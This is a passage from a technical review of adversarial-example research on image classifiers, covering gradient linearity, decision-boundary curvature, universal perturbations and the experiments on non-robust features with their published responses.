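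The theorem no longer applies after training, so the researchers tested its prediction on trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained a convolutional network at each size. Accuracy on clean images stayed the same, but the gradients and the vulnerability grew roughly in proportion to $\sqrt n$. Stronger adversarial training weakened this growth and eventually removed it.

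Copying pixels adds no information. A network could average the copies and then behave exactly like a network for the small images, with no extra vulnerability. Ordinary training didn't produce such a network, so the extra vulnerability here came from training and was not an inevitable result of having more inputs.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that, across several training methods, the average size of the gradient almost completely determined how vulnerable a network was. However, both this comparison and the enlargement test used tiny changes, for which a linear approximation is most accurate. The budget was 0.5% of the pixel range in the comparison, little more than one of the 255 steps in an image file, and about a fifth of a step in the enlargement test.

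Two predictions of linear theory also hold for a small non-linear network. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) replaced a linear classifier with a two-layer ReLU network on artificial data. As overparameterisation increased, the ordinary error under attack rose, while the error under attacks that preserve the true label fell.

### How straight networks are near an image

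If the loss were linear throughout the budget, no attack could do better than a single gradient step. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) compared attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 4/255. The network classified 38.0% of images correctly under the fast gradient sign method, but only 0.5% under seven steps of projected gradient descent. Salvatore and colleagues count this advantage of repeated steps as evidence against the linear theory. Still, the single step caused most of the drop in accuracy, since ordinary networks of this type classify about 95% of clean images correctly.

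Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, studied the path between an image and its adversarial version. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and they computed exactly where each linear piece begins and ends along the path. The path crossed many pieces, typically more than a path of the same length in a random direction. Many pieces could still have nearly the same slope, so they compared the gradients along the path with the gradient at the original image. The average difference was more than 250%, so the gradient at the image is a poor guide to the rest of the path.

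The most detailed measurements are in *How Local Is Local Enough?* by Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026), who studied seven image encoders, including one from CLIP. They increased the size of a perturbation until the encoder's response differed from the linear prediction by more than 10% in size or direction. For random perturbations, the median size at which this happened ranged from 0.05 to 0.31 of a step on the 0-to-255 scale across the encoders. A budget of 8/255 allows changes of up to 8 steps, which is far larger.

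They also tested DeepFool, the method that the universal perturbation algorithm uses to find its corrections. DeepFool approximates the classifier as linear and steps just past the nearest boundary predicted by that approximation, so on a truly linear classifier the first step would always change the label. On four ImageNet classifiers, it did so for only 8.5% to 39.4% of images. Even so, the first step changed the gap between the two class scores by a median of 66% to 94% of the predicted amount. The linear approximation is therefore useful for finding a harmful direction, but it doesn't accurately predict where the label will change.

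### Slope and curvature in robust networks

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that fine-tuning their CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples made its loss much less curved, and so closer to linear, around test images. If networks were vulnerable because they are too linear, robust training should have the opposite effect. The fine-tuned network's accuracy was 61.0% under the one-step attack and 57.2% under seven steps, so the extra steps gained the attacker little.

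They explain the benefit with a quadratic approximation of the loss. Let $g$ be the gradient at an image, $\nu$ the largest curvature, and $c$ the rise in loss needed to change the label. The distance to the nearest adversarial example is then at least

$$\frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right).$$

As the curvature approaches zero, this becomes $c/\|g\|$. With $c$ and $\|g\|$ both equal to 1, the guaranteed distance is 1 for a linear loss and 0.36 for a curvature of 10. If the loss is linear and the slope is 0.1, the distance is 10. A linear function can therefore be very robust if its slope is small.

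To test whether low curvature causes robustness or merely accompanies it, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalised changes in the gradient near each training image, without training on adversarial examples. Under attacks with perturbations of up to 8/255, a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy rose from 0.0% to 36.3%. Adversarial training reached 43.7%, so reducing curvature can produce much of the same benefit.

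This doesn't quite contradict Goodfellow and colleagues, because a linear classifier can have a sharply curved loss. If logistic regression gives an image a score of 5 for the correct class, the loss is about 0.007 and nearly flat. An attack that lowers the score by 10 raises the loss to about 5, whereas extrapolating from the slope at the original image gives about 0.07. The evidence from ReLU pieces and DeepFool tests the original argument more directly than the curvature measurements do, because it concerns the network's outputs rather than the loss.

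Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, separate slope from non-linearity. They define $\gamma$ as the largest gap between the loss and its linear prediction anywhere within the budget. For every allowed perturbation $\delta$,

$$|L(x+\delta)-L(x)| \leq |\delta\cdot\nabla_x L(x)|+\gamma.$$

An attack can succeed because the loss is steep or because it departs from a straight line, so a robust network has to limit both. Adversarial training with only one or two attack steps produced networks with a jagged loss and $\gamma$ around 10, and their accuracy under a strong attack was 0%. With four or more steps, $\gamma$ fell to around 0.1 and accuracy under attack rose to about 46%.

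The two terms are linked, however, because the usual loss can't fall below zero. If the loss is small at an image and nearly straight around it, its slope must be small too, since a steep line would go below zero on one side. In symbols, $|\delta\cdot\nabla_x L(x)| \leq L(x)+\gamma$. A penalty on non-linearity therefore also limits the slope on correctly classified images, so the success of such penalties doesn't show that straightness by itself protects a network.

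The 2026 measurements suggest that adversarial training mainly reduces the slope. Szymkowiak and colleagues compared ImageNet networks with increasing amounts of adversarial training. The predicted response to a small random perturbation shrank about 41-fold in length, but the range over which the prediction held barely changed, staying between 0.20 and 0.23 of a pixel step. This is compatible with the earlier studies that found robust networks straighter, because those studies measured absolute curvature, which can fall along with the slope without the function becoming any straighter relative to its slope. Szymkowiak and colleagues also measured encoder outputs along random directions, and the loss along an attack direction may behave differently.

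A test that varied linearity while holding the slope fixed would be more decisive. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) has a similar aim. It alters training data to push networks towards linear behaviour and reports that they become more vulnerable to the fast gradient sign method. But it uses that vulnerability as its measure of linearity, so we can't tell from the result whether linearity is the cause.

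One part of the argument still holds, which is that thousands of tiny input changes can add up to a large change in the output when they follow the gradient, while random ones mostly cancel. How much damage they do depends on how steep the function is compared with the margin they have to overcome, and neither linearity nor a large number of inputs makes a function steep in that sense. This effect also doesn't explain universal perturbations in deep networks, because it involves the slope at one image and not how the slopes at different images are related.

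## Measurements of decision boundaries near natural images

A universal perturbation causes far more misclassifications than random noise of the same length, so the decision boundaries near different images must have something in common. They might face in similar directions or bend in similar ways. Researchers have measured both, mostly on small or older convolutional networks.

### Boundary normals that crowd into few directions

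Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues began with the directions. For many ImageNet images they computed the minimal perturbation $r(x)$ on CaffeNet, which is normal to the boundary. They scaled each one to length 1 and made them the columns of a matrix:

$$N = \left[\frac{r(x_1)}{\|r(x_1)\|_2}\;\cdots\;\frac{r(x_n)}{\|r(x_n)\|_2}\right].$$

A singular value decomposition describes such a matrix by a list of perpendicular directions, the singular vectors. The first captures as much of the columns' total squared length as possible, the second as much of the rest as possible, and so on. Each singular value is the square root of the amount its vector captures. A linear two-class classifier has parallel normals, so the first singular value is $\sqrt{n}$ and the others are zero. If all the normals were perpendicular to one another, every singular value would be 1.

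The singular values of the matrix of normals to CaffeNet's decision boundary fell quickly, while those of a matrix of random unit vectors fell slowly. Most of the length of CaffeNet's normals therefore lies in a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the space of images. But random vectors are a weak baseline, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, so the singular values of a matrix of photographs would also fall quickly.

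The researchers also tested whether vectors in the subspace are especially likely to change the network's labels. They drew a random vector of length 2,000 from the span of the first 100 singular vectors (all the vectors that can be made by adding multiples of them) and added it to images they had not used to find the subspace. It changed nearly 38% of the labels, compared with 10% for a random vector from the whole image space.

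Simple arithmetic explains why the rate is about 38%. Suppose that every normal lies wholly in the subspace and that every boundary is flat and 50 away from its image. A random vector of length 2,000 in 100 dimensions has a typical component of $2{,}000/\sqrt{100} = 200$ along any given normal, four times the distance to the boundary. But the vector is as likely to point away from the boundary as towards it, so it should change about 40% of the labels. The close match is partly luck, because the distances vary and the normals lie only partly in the subspace. The universal perturbation algorithm reaches 85% at the same length because it searches for a vector that changes many labels instead of drawing one at random.

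### What flat boundaries can explain

In *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues turned this picture into a theorem. They measured lengths in units of the minimal perturbation, so that every image lies at distance 1 from its boundary, and assumed that the boundary near each image is flat or at least no further away than a flat one would be. If all the normals lie in a subspace of $m$ dimensions, there is a universal direction of length at most

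$$\frac{\sqrt{em}}{\delta}$$

that changes the labels of at least a share $1-\delta$ of the images, when the attacker may add or subtract it for each image. Here $e$ is about 2.718. If only part of each normal's length lies in the subspace, the bound grows in inverse proportion to that part.

The proof uses a vector drawn at random from the subspace. A length of several times $\sqrt{m}$ is enough to move most images across the decision boundary, as with random noise but with $m$ dimensions instead of $d$. If random vectors change a share $1-\delta$ of the labels on average, at least one vector must change at least that share.

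A linear classifier with $L$ classes satisfies the theorem with $m = L-1$, because every normal is a difference between two of its $L$ weight vectors. For 1,000 classes and $\delta = 0.2$, the bound is $\sqrt{2.718 \times 999}/0.2$, or about 260. Random noise needs about 390 in these units, and the perturbation the algorithm found for CaffeNet has a length of about 40, so the theorem guarantees very little at this scale. It guarantees even less for deep networks, whose normals typically spread over more dimensions than there are classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that flat boundaries cannot fully explain universal perturbations.

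The arithmetic does not quite support that conclusion. The figure of 390 is a typical length, whereas 260 is a guarantee for 80% of images, which the theorem reaches with a crude estimate. A closer calculation for the same random vectors gives about 125. That is still three times the observed length, but a well-chosen vector in the same subspace could be much shorter than a random one. The theorem therefore does not explain the observed length, but that length could still be compatible with flat boundaries.

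Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a version for two-class networks that uses quantities one can measure on held-out data. They take the gradient direction at each input and compute $s_k$, the share of total squared length that the top $k$ directions capture. If $s_k$ is 0.9, for example, at least 87% of inputs have gradients with at least half their length in the subspace spanned by those $k$ directions. An attacker who stays inside this subspace can change the label of most inputs close to the boundary, provided the gradients are strong and do not change too quickly. But the attacker may pick a different vector for each input, so the result concerns a universal direction only when $k = 1$.

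### Boundaries that bend around the image

The second theorem of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues relies on the curvature of the decision boundary and makes no assumption about its normals. They count curvature as positive where the boundary bends around the image and negative where it bends away.

Take an image at distance 1 from its boundary, and suppose that in some plane the boundary is a circle of radius 100 with the image just inside it. A step at right angles to the normal would never reach a flat boundary. Here it reaches the circle after

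$$\sqrt{100^2-99^2} \approx 14,$$

and it does so whether it goes left or right. A shared direction of positive curvature can therefore yield a universal vector, because the attacker doesn't need to know which way each boundary faces.

The theorem's condition concerns slices through the boundary. For nearly every image, take the plane that contains the normal and a random direction from some subspace of $m$ dimensions. In at least a share $1-\beta$ of these planes, a quadratic approximation of the boundary must bend around the image with a strength of at least $\kappa$, and the image's region must end there or sooner. If so, a single vector of length at most

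$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{m}}\;\frac{1}{\kappa}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}}$$

changes at least a share $1-\delta-\beta$ of the labels. With $m = 100$, $\delta = 0.2$ and $\kappa = 0.01$, the bound is about 31, shorter than the perturbation found for CaffeNet. This value of $\kappa$ is only an illustration. Dohmatob and colleagues object that the condition is hard to check in practice, because it depends on the closest boundary point of every input.

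### Testing the curved directions

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for such a subspace in LeNet, a small convolutional network they had trained on CIFAR-10. They computed the second derivatives of the gap between the two class scores at the boundary points nearest to 100 training images, averaged them, and kept the directions with the largest positive curvature. The boundary near 1,000 images they had not used was also positively curved on average in these directions, as long as they kept few enough directions.

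They then drew random vectors from the subspace, each a fifth as long as random noise must be to change the labels of most images. These vectors changed nearly 85% of the labels. The 2017 algorithm did about as well but needed at least 2,000 images. Random vectors from the subspace of normals changed fewer labels.

If there were only two classes and the boundary between them were flat, such random vectors would change at most half of the labels on average. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the 85% figure does not strictly rule out flat boundaries. The weaker result for the subspace of normals is better evidence that bending contributes.

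The universal perturbations that the 2017 algorithm finds also point in these directions, although the algorithm does not use curvature. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues plotted slices through the decision boundaries of LeNet and CaffeNet. The boundaries bent strongly around the image along universal perturbations and were almost flat along random directions.

Different networks share some of the curved directions. The researchers compared the subspaces of LeNet and NiN, another CIFAR-10 network, by computing principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other, and each later one is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to those already used. The first few angles were very small, unlike those between random subspaces. On ImageNet, a direction computed for CaffeNet was also positively curved for VGG-16 at most of the images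 shown. This overlap could explain why universal perturbations transfer between convolutional networks. The subspace also contains many nearly perpendicular vectors, which would explain why the algorithm finds a different perturbation each time.

### How much of the boundary bends

In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) measured the curvature of the decision boundaries of LeNet and NiN in all directions near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The boundary was almost flat in the large majority of directions and clearly curved in a few. Curvature was negative on average. This is compatible with the second theorem, which needs positive curvature only in a small subspace, so the boundary can curve the other way in most of its remaining curved directions.

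They also collected the 200 curved directions that the images shared most strongly, out of 3,072 dimensions, and measured what fraction of a vector's length lay in their span:

| Vector | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal adversarial perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Noise confined to the subspace changed many more labels than noise of the same size outside it. The subspace is not simply where photographs vary most, since the last row shows that two photographs differ less in these directions than two samples of random noise would. The directions look like small patches of stripes.

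The decision boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces, so its curvature is zero on each piece and undefined where the pieces meet. These studies estimate curvature by comparing gradients a small distance apart, which measures how quickly the boundary's orientation changes from piece to piece.

Paiton and colleagues avoided this problem in 2026 by training networks with smooth units, and again found mostly negative average curvature near CIFAR-10 images. They also dispute the earlier formulas. When they applied one from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis to a sphere, whose curvature is known, the errors were sometimes enormous. The printed formula omits a step that scales the gradient to length 1, and Fawzi and colleagues print it the same way. If their code also omitted the step, their curvature values are unreliable. An older formula that includes the step was also wrong on the sphere,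 but only by the amount that one extra curvature of zero would produce, so its other values were correct. The 85% fooling rate does not depend on the formula, because the researchers measured it by adding the vectors and observing the network's output.

These measurements also count against the early suspicion that adversarial examples sit in tiny isolated pockets. For each of 100 images, Paiton and colleagues found 50 perpendicular directions in which the boundary was close. In an ordinary network, a step of L2 length 0.5 along any of the first ten directions changed the label of every image. An adversarially trained network kept 65.4% accuracy along the first direction and 87.2% along the tenth. Between these directions the distance to the boundary mostly grew smoothly, so the misclassified region around an image is broad. But each image had its own set of directions, so the result doesn't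 show that images share them.

Fawzi and colleagues tested more directly whether adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets, using CaffeNet. They took an ordinary image and an adversarial example with the same predicted label, and searched for a path between them along which the label never changed. They found one for all 1,000 pairs they tried. They checked only sampled points along each path, so they could have missed a short break. Still, the result suggests that an image altered to be classified as "puma" usually lies in the same connected region as photographs of pumas.

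### Accuracy and vulnerability along the same directions

Networks can be highly sensitive to a few directions that hardly vary between photographs. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, found that a network relies on these directions to classify images correctly, so they are not a dispensable by-product of training.

For each class, they found the directions in which that class's boundary curved most, averaged over many images. Then they moved images along these directions and recorded the class scores. When they added a faint pattern of diamond stripes to an image of a deer, a NiN network labelled it a frog, and the same pattern worked on most other images. The frog score rose whether they added or subtracted the pattern, whereas a linear function would have risen in one case and fallen in the other. The response was nearly the same whatever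 else was in the picture. Moving images along directions of negative curvature pushed them out of the class, and moving them along flat directions had almost no effect.

Jetley and colleagues next projected each image onto only the most curved directions, discarding its components in all others, and measured accuracy again. In many cases, the networks could make most of their usual decisions from a fairly small number of these directions. The same number of flat directions was much less useful. When the researchers confined DeepFool to different subspaces, it needed only small perturbations in the subspaces that the networks relied on for accuracy and large ones elsewhere.

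Tanay and Griffin had guessed that deep networks are vulnerable because they overfit. These results count against that guess, since training and test accuracy were nearly identical in the most vulnerable directions and diverged only in the less sensitive ones. The link between each direction and a class could also explain dominant labels without assuming that those labels occupy large regions. A universal perturbation may contain a pattern that the network treats as evidence for one class, so images of many kinds move into that class.

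Jetley and colleagues concluded that suppressing these directions must reduce accuracy. They shrank ImageNet pictures to 100 pixels per side and enlarged them before AlexNet classified them. Accuracy fell from 57.75% to 48.1%, while perturbations computed for the unprotected network now changed 41.65% of the labels instead of all of them. Making the perturbations ten times longer raised that rate to 88.3%, and they were still only about 1.5% as long as the images. This is good evidence against filtering the input of an existing network. It is weaker evidence about training a new one, which could learn to respond differently to the same directions.

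The study also makes the evidence for curvature harder to interpret, because the directions with the strongest curvature were largely those in which the class score changed fastest. When Jetley and colleagues replaced them with the singular vectors of a matrix of DeepFool perturbations, which are computed without second derivatives, accuracy followed much the same pattern. So the subspace of curved directions and the subspace of normals probably overlap, and an experiment on either also tests part of the other.

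### Shared sensitivity in the early layers

One can also find universal perturbations without looking at boundaries at all. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a pattern that disturbs a chosen hidden layer as much as possible. If $f_i(x)$ is the output of layer $i$, a small perturbation $v$ changes it by about $J_i(x)v$, where the Jacobian $J_i(x)$ is the matrix of the layer's derivatives with respect to the pixels. They solved

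$$\max_v \sum_j \|J_i(x_j)\,v\|_q^q \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|v\|_\infty = 10,$$

usually with $q = 10$, which gives extra weight to the units that change most. When both norms are the L2 norm, the solution is the first singular vector of all the Jacobians stacked on top of one another. For other norms it is a generalised singular vector, and the researchers found it with an iterative method that never has to write out the enormous matrix.

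The best perturbations computed from 64 images changed 60% of labels on VGG-19, 52% on VGG-16 and 44% on ResNet-50, measured on 50,000 images. A perturbation computed from only 16 images changed 56% on VGG-19, while the 2017 algorithm reached only about 20% using 128 images. The VGG-19 perturbation also changed 60% of labels on VGG-16, more than the perturbation computed for VGG-16.

The method uses neither labels nor class scores, so the common weakness must already exist before the network compares classes. Layers near the input gave the best perturbations, which were full of edge-like patterns. Khrulkov and Oseledets suggest that all these networks learn to detect edges early on, and that a pattern full of false edges disrupts them whatever the picture shows. Their explanation fits the stripes that Fawzi and colleagues found.

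However, a larger change in a hidden layer does not always fool the network more often. In VGG-16, one layer had a singular value of 1,166 and gave a fooling rate of 52%, while a later layer had a singular value of 6,283 and gave 50%. A change in a hidden layer affects the prediction only if later layers carry it through to the class scores.

### Why training would align the boundaries

Correlated boundaries explain how one vector can fool a network on many images, but not why training produces the correlation. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, trace it to the data. They trained a deep network on artificial points in 100 dimensions, where one direction separated the two classes and the others held only noise. The median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along the separating direction and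 102 when they searched in three random dimensions perpendicular to it. Training had placed the boundary close to the points along the direction that distinguished the classes and left the network nearly insensitive to changes in other directions.

The useful directions in photographs are not known in advance, so the researchers sorted directions by spatial frequency, from broad shading to fine detail. The decision boundaries of ImageNet networks were close to the images in low-frequency directions and far away in high-frequency ones. When the researchers swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks, the short distances largely moved to the high frequencies. The architecture alone would not have produced this change. On CIFAR-10 the distances were more even across frequencies, but a network trained on images without high frequencies was much less sensitive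 to them and still classified 89.67% of test images correctly.

This gives a plausible reason for shared normals. If the same patterns distinguish classes in many images, training will place boundaries across those patterns near many images. This reason doesn't explain why a faint trace of a pattern would outweigh everything else in the image.

Jetley and colleagues suggest another explanation for the curvature. Contrast can reverse in natural scenes, since a black bird and a white bird against the same sky are both birds. A network that learns to ignore the sign of a pattern would respond the same way whether the pattern is added or subtracted, so its boundary would bend around the image on both sides. Jetley and colleagues expected MNIST networks to be an exception because every MNIST digit has the same contrast. One could test this directly by training networks on images with fixed contrast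 and on images with reversible contrast, then comparing the curvature.

The measurements of shared normals and shared curvature come from convolutional networks that were already old or small by 2018. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) still cites that early work for the claim that boundaries share a subspace of normals, and studies the least sensitive directions of intermediate layers. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) includes a vision transformer and finds that adversarial perturbations are close to low rank, meaning that a few row and column patterns describe each perturbation's pixel grid well. This doesn't show that boundaries share normals, because two perturbations can both be close to low rank and still be perpendicular to each other. To learn whether a transformer's boundaries share normals, one would have to put the perturbations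 of many images into a single matrix, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did for CaffeNet, and then test the resulting subspace on new images.

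## Experiments that retrain networks on altered data

The frequency-swapping experiment suggests that training places decision boundaries across the patterns that distinguish classes. If so, an adversarial perturbation may contain such patterns. Researchers can test this by training a new network on perturbed images and checking whether it can classify ordinary photographs. If perturbations exploit only quirks of the original network, the new network should learn nothing useful from them.

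Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) ran this test in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, and the new network did learn. They concluded that photographs contain non-robust features, and that networks come to rely on these features because ordinary training rewards anything that predicts the label.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a single number, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. With two classes labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho>0$, if

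$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[y\cdot f(x)\right]\geq\rho.$$

Such a feature tends to be higher for one class than for the other. It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma>0$, if it stays correlated with the label when an attacker picks the worst perturbation from the allowed set $\Delta(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\right]\geq\gamma.$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some $\rho$ clearly above zero but fails the second even for $\gamma=0$.

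Suppose the feature $f$ is $+1$ for every cat and $-1$ for every dog. If the largest allowed perturbation can shift $f$ by 0.1, the worst-case correlation of $f$ with the label is 0.9, so the feature is robust. If it can shift $f$ by 3, the worst case is $-2$, so the feature is non-robust even though it predicts the label perfectly on clean images.

In this framework, a classifier computes a weighted sum of its features and chooses the label by the sign of the sum. In a deep network, the features are the outputs of the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores. Ordinary training gives no advantage to a robust feature over an equally useful non-robust one, but adversarial training does, because relying on a feature that the attacker can reverse raises the worst-case loss.

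### Images rebuilt from a robust network

The first experiment tries to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. Nobody can list the features of a photograph and delete some of them, so the researchers used a robust network as a filter:

1. Train a network adversarially with an L2 budget of 0.5.
2. For each training image $x$, pick another training image at random as a starting point.
3. Adjust the pixels of the starting image over 1,000 steps of gradient descent so that the robust network's penultimate layer responds to it much as it responds to $x$.
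4. Give the result the label of $x$.
5. Train a new network on these images in the ordinary way, and test it on unaltered test images.

The starting image is unrelated to the label, so whatever remains of it should not help predict the label. Only the features that the robust network uses should help. As a control, the researchers also rebuilt the images with an ordinary network instead of the robust one. The table gives accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set.

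| Training | Clean images | L2 budget 0.25 | L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt with the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt with an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The network in the third row was not trained on adversarial examples, but it resisted many attacks. The result also held when the new network had a different architecture from the network used to rebuild the images, so the images don't simply encode the first network's weights. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) point out in *Discussion and Author Responses* that no component of ordinary training can cause vulnerability on every data set, because the same components produced some robustness on this one.

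The robustness is partial, though, and it ultimately comes from the first network's adversarial training. Poor generalisation explains part of the shortfall. At the smaller budget, a network of this kind kept 77.33% accuracy on the rebuilt images it had trained on, 62.49% on rebuilt test images and 48.27% on ordinary test images.

### Learning from images that all look mislabelled

The second experiment keeps the non-robust features and makes everything else useless or misleading:

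1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a target class $t$ for each training image.
3. Use projected gradient descent, with an L2 budget of 0.5, to perturb the image until the network classifies it as $t$.
4. Replace the image's label with $t$.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the perturbed images and their new labels, and test it on unaltered images with their true labels.

To a person, the new training set looks like photographs with the wrong labels. In one version, the researchers chose each target label at random. In the other, they relabeled each class as the next one on the list, so every cat was labeled "deer" and every deer "dog". They repeated both versions with an L2 budget of 3 on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's animals into nine broad classes.

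| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10 and 11% on Restricted ImageNet. The new networks did far better on unperturbed photographs, although only the perturbations in their training images agreed with the labels. On CIFAR-10.1, a separate test set that other researchers collected later, they scored 55% with random targets and 44% with fixed ones. The Restricted ImageNet results are harder to interpret because 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes it draws on are dogs, so a network could score well mostly by recognising dogs.

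### Why fixed targets make the stricter test

With random targets, a robust feature can become weakly predictive of the new labels. Suppose the attack shifts the earlier feature, which is $+1$ for cats and $-1$ for dogs, by 0.1 towards the target. Images with the target "cat" are half cats, now at $1.1$, and half dogs, now at $-0.9$, so their average is $0.1$. Images with the target "dog" average $-0.1$. A network could learn the feature from this difference and use it on clean images.

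With fixed targets, every cat is labeled "dog" and has a feature value of $0.9$, while every dog is labeled "cat" and has a feature value of $-0.9$. A network that learns this feature will get clean images wrong, so any accuracy it achieves on true labels comes despite the robust features.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much robust features could contribute to these results. Goh took the ten features of a robust linear classifier, whose robustness can be proved exactly, and trained a new linear classifier on those features alone. It reached 23.5% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images with random targets and 6.81%, which is worse than chance, with fixed targets. Goh compared the 23.5% with an accuracy of 88%, but that is the Restricted ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 result is 63.3%, so these ten features could account for about a quarter of the accuracy above chance. More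 complex robust features could account for more, so the random-target result is weak evidence for non-robust features. With fixed targets, Goh found no leakage and judged it plausible that non-robust features drive most of the accuracy.

Ilyas and colleagues also tested the network trained with fixed targets against test labels shifted in the same way as the training labels. It agreed with the true labels on 43.7% of images and with the shifted labels on 16.2%. When they computed the training perturbations against a robust network instead, the newly trained network agreed with the true labels on 5.8% of images and with the shifted labels on 65.5%. It had learned from the visible content and called most cats "deer". Shifting the training labels consistently was therefore not enough to produce correct classification, so the first network's success depended on what the perturbations contained.

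### A model with two Gaussian clouds

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a case simple enough for exact mathematics. Each of two classes is a Gaussian cloud of points, one centred at $\mu$ and the other at $-\mu$, and both clouds have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how widely the points spread in each direction. The most accurate classifier is

$$\mathrm{sign}\left(x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu\right).$$

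The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives a large weight to directions in which the points hardly vary. In such a direction, a step that is small in the L2 norm is large compared with the spread of the data, and this mismatch makes the classifier vulnerable.

Suppose two classes differ along two directions. Along the first, they are centred at $\pm1$ with a standard deviation of 1. Along the second, they are centred at $\pm0.1$ with a standard deviation of 0.05. The formula gives the directions weights of 1 and 40, and the resulting classifier is right 98.7% of the time. An attacker who can move each point by 0.2 lowers that to 9%. A classifier that uses only the first direction is right 84% of the time on clean points and 79% under attack.

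This example also reproduces the fixed-target experiment. Suppose we move every point by 0.2 towards the other class, almost entirely in the second direction, and swap the labels. The points' positions in the first direction still match their old labels, but in the second direction they have crossed over and match their new ones. A classifier fitted to these data gives the first direction a weight of about $-1$ and the second a weight of about 40. It classifies 91% of clean points correctly, although every label in its training set was wrong.

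Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundaries also depend on low-variance directions, but in the account described here those directions carry real information about the class. The fixed-target experiment favours this account over overfitting, because a network cannot learn to classify new photographs from directions that carry no information about them.

In the Gaussian model, adversarial training learns the correct centres but overestimates the spread, because it mixes the true covariance $\Sigma$ with one that is equal in all directions. The overestimate matters most in directions where the true spread is small, so the classifier puts less weight on the non-robust direction and becomes less accurate on clean points. The researchers note that this trade-off isn't universal. They constructed a two-dimensional data set on which ordinary training learns an accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial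 training finds one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

### Shared features and transfer

Non-robust features could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, which overfitting does not easily explain. These features are in the data, so two networks trained on similar photographs are likely to learn many of the same ones, and a perturbation that reverses them for one network will often reverse them for the other. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that universal perturbations may also be non-robust features. Researchers can test this by repeating the retraining experiment with universal perturbations.

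One experiment tested the explanation of transfer by training five other architectures on a fixed-target training set computed on a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from this set were also, after ordinary training, fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Five architectures are a small sample, but the result is what one would expect if transfer depends on shared features.

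### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

The online journal *Distill* published several comments on the paper, with replies. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that contain no such features. The method attacks a network $f$ while keeping ten other networks $f_i$, trained from different random starting weights, on the correct label. It minimises

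$$L(f,x,t)+\mathbb{E}_i\left[L(f_i,x,y)\right],$$

where $y$ is the true label and $t$ the target. At an L-infinity budget of 8/255, these perturbations made $f$ choose the target class 98.6% of the time but succeeded on a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary projected gradient descent succeeded 99.6% and 52.1% of the time.

Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with these perturbations. The new network predicted the true label for only 2.5% of clean test images and the shifted label for 75.9%, so it had learned nothing about the classes from the perturbations. Some adversarial examples therefore depend on peculiarities of the network they fool.

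In a second example, the data have no vulnerable directions. Each image is all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the images have the wrong label. A simple classifier resists changes of up to 0.9 on a scale where black is $-1$ and white is $+1$. A ResNet-18 was still robust after a single pass through its 10,000 training images. Once it had been trained until it fitted 99.9% of them, a change of 0.01 was enough to change its prediction for almost every test image. It had to bend its decision boundary sharply to fit the wrong labels.

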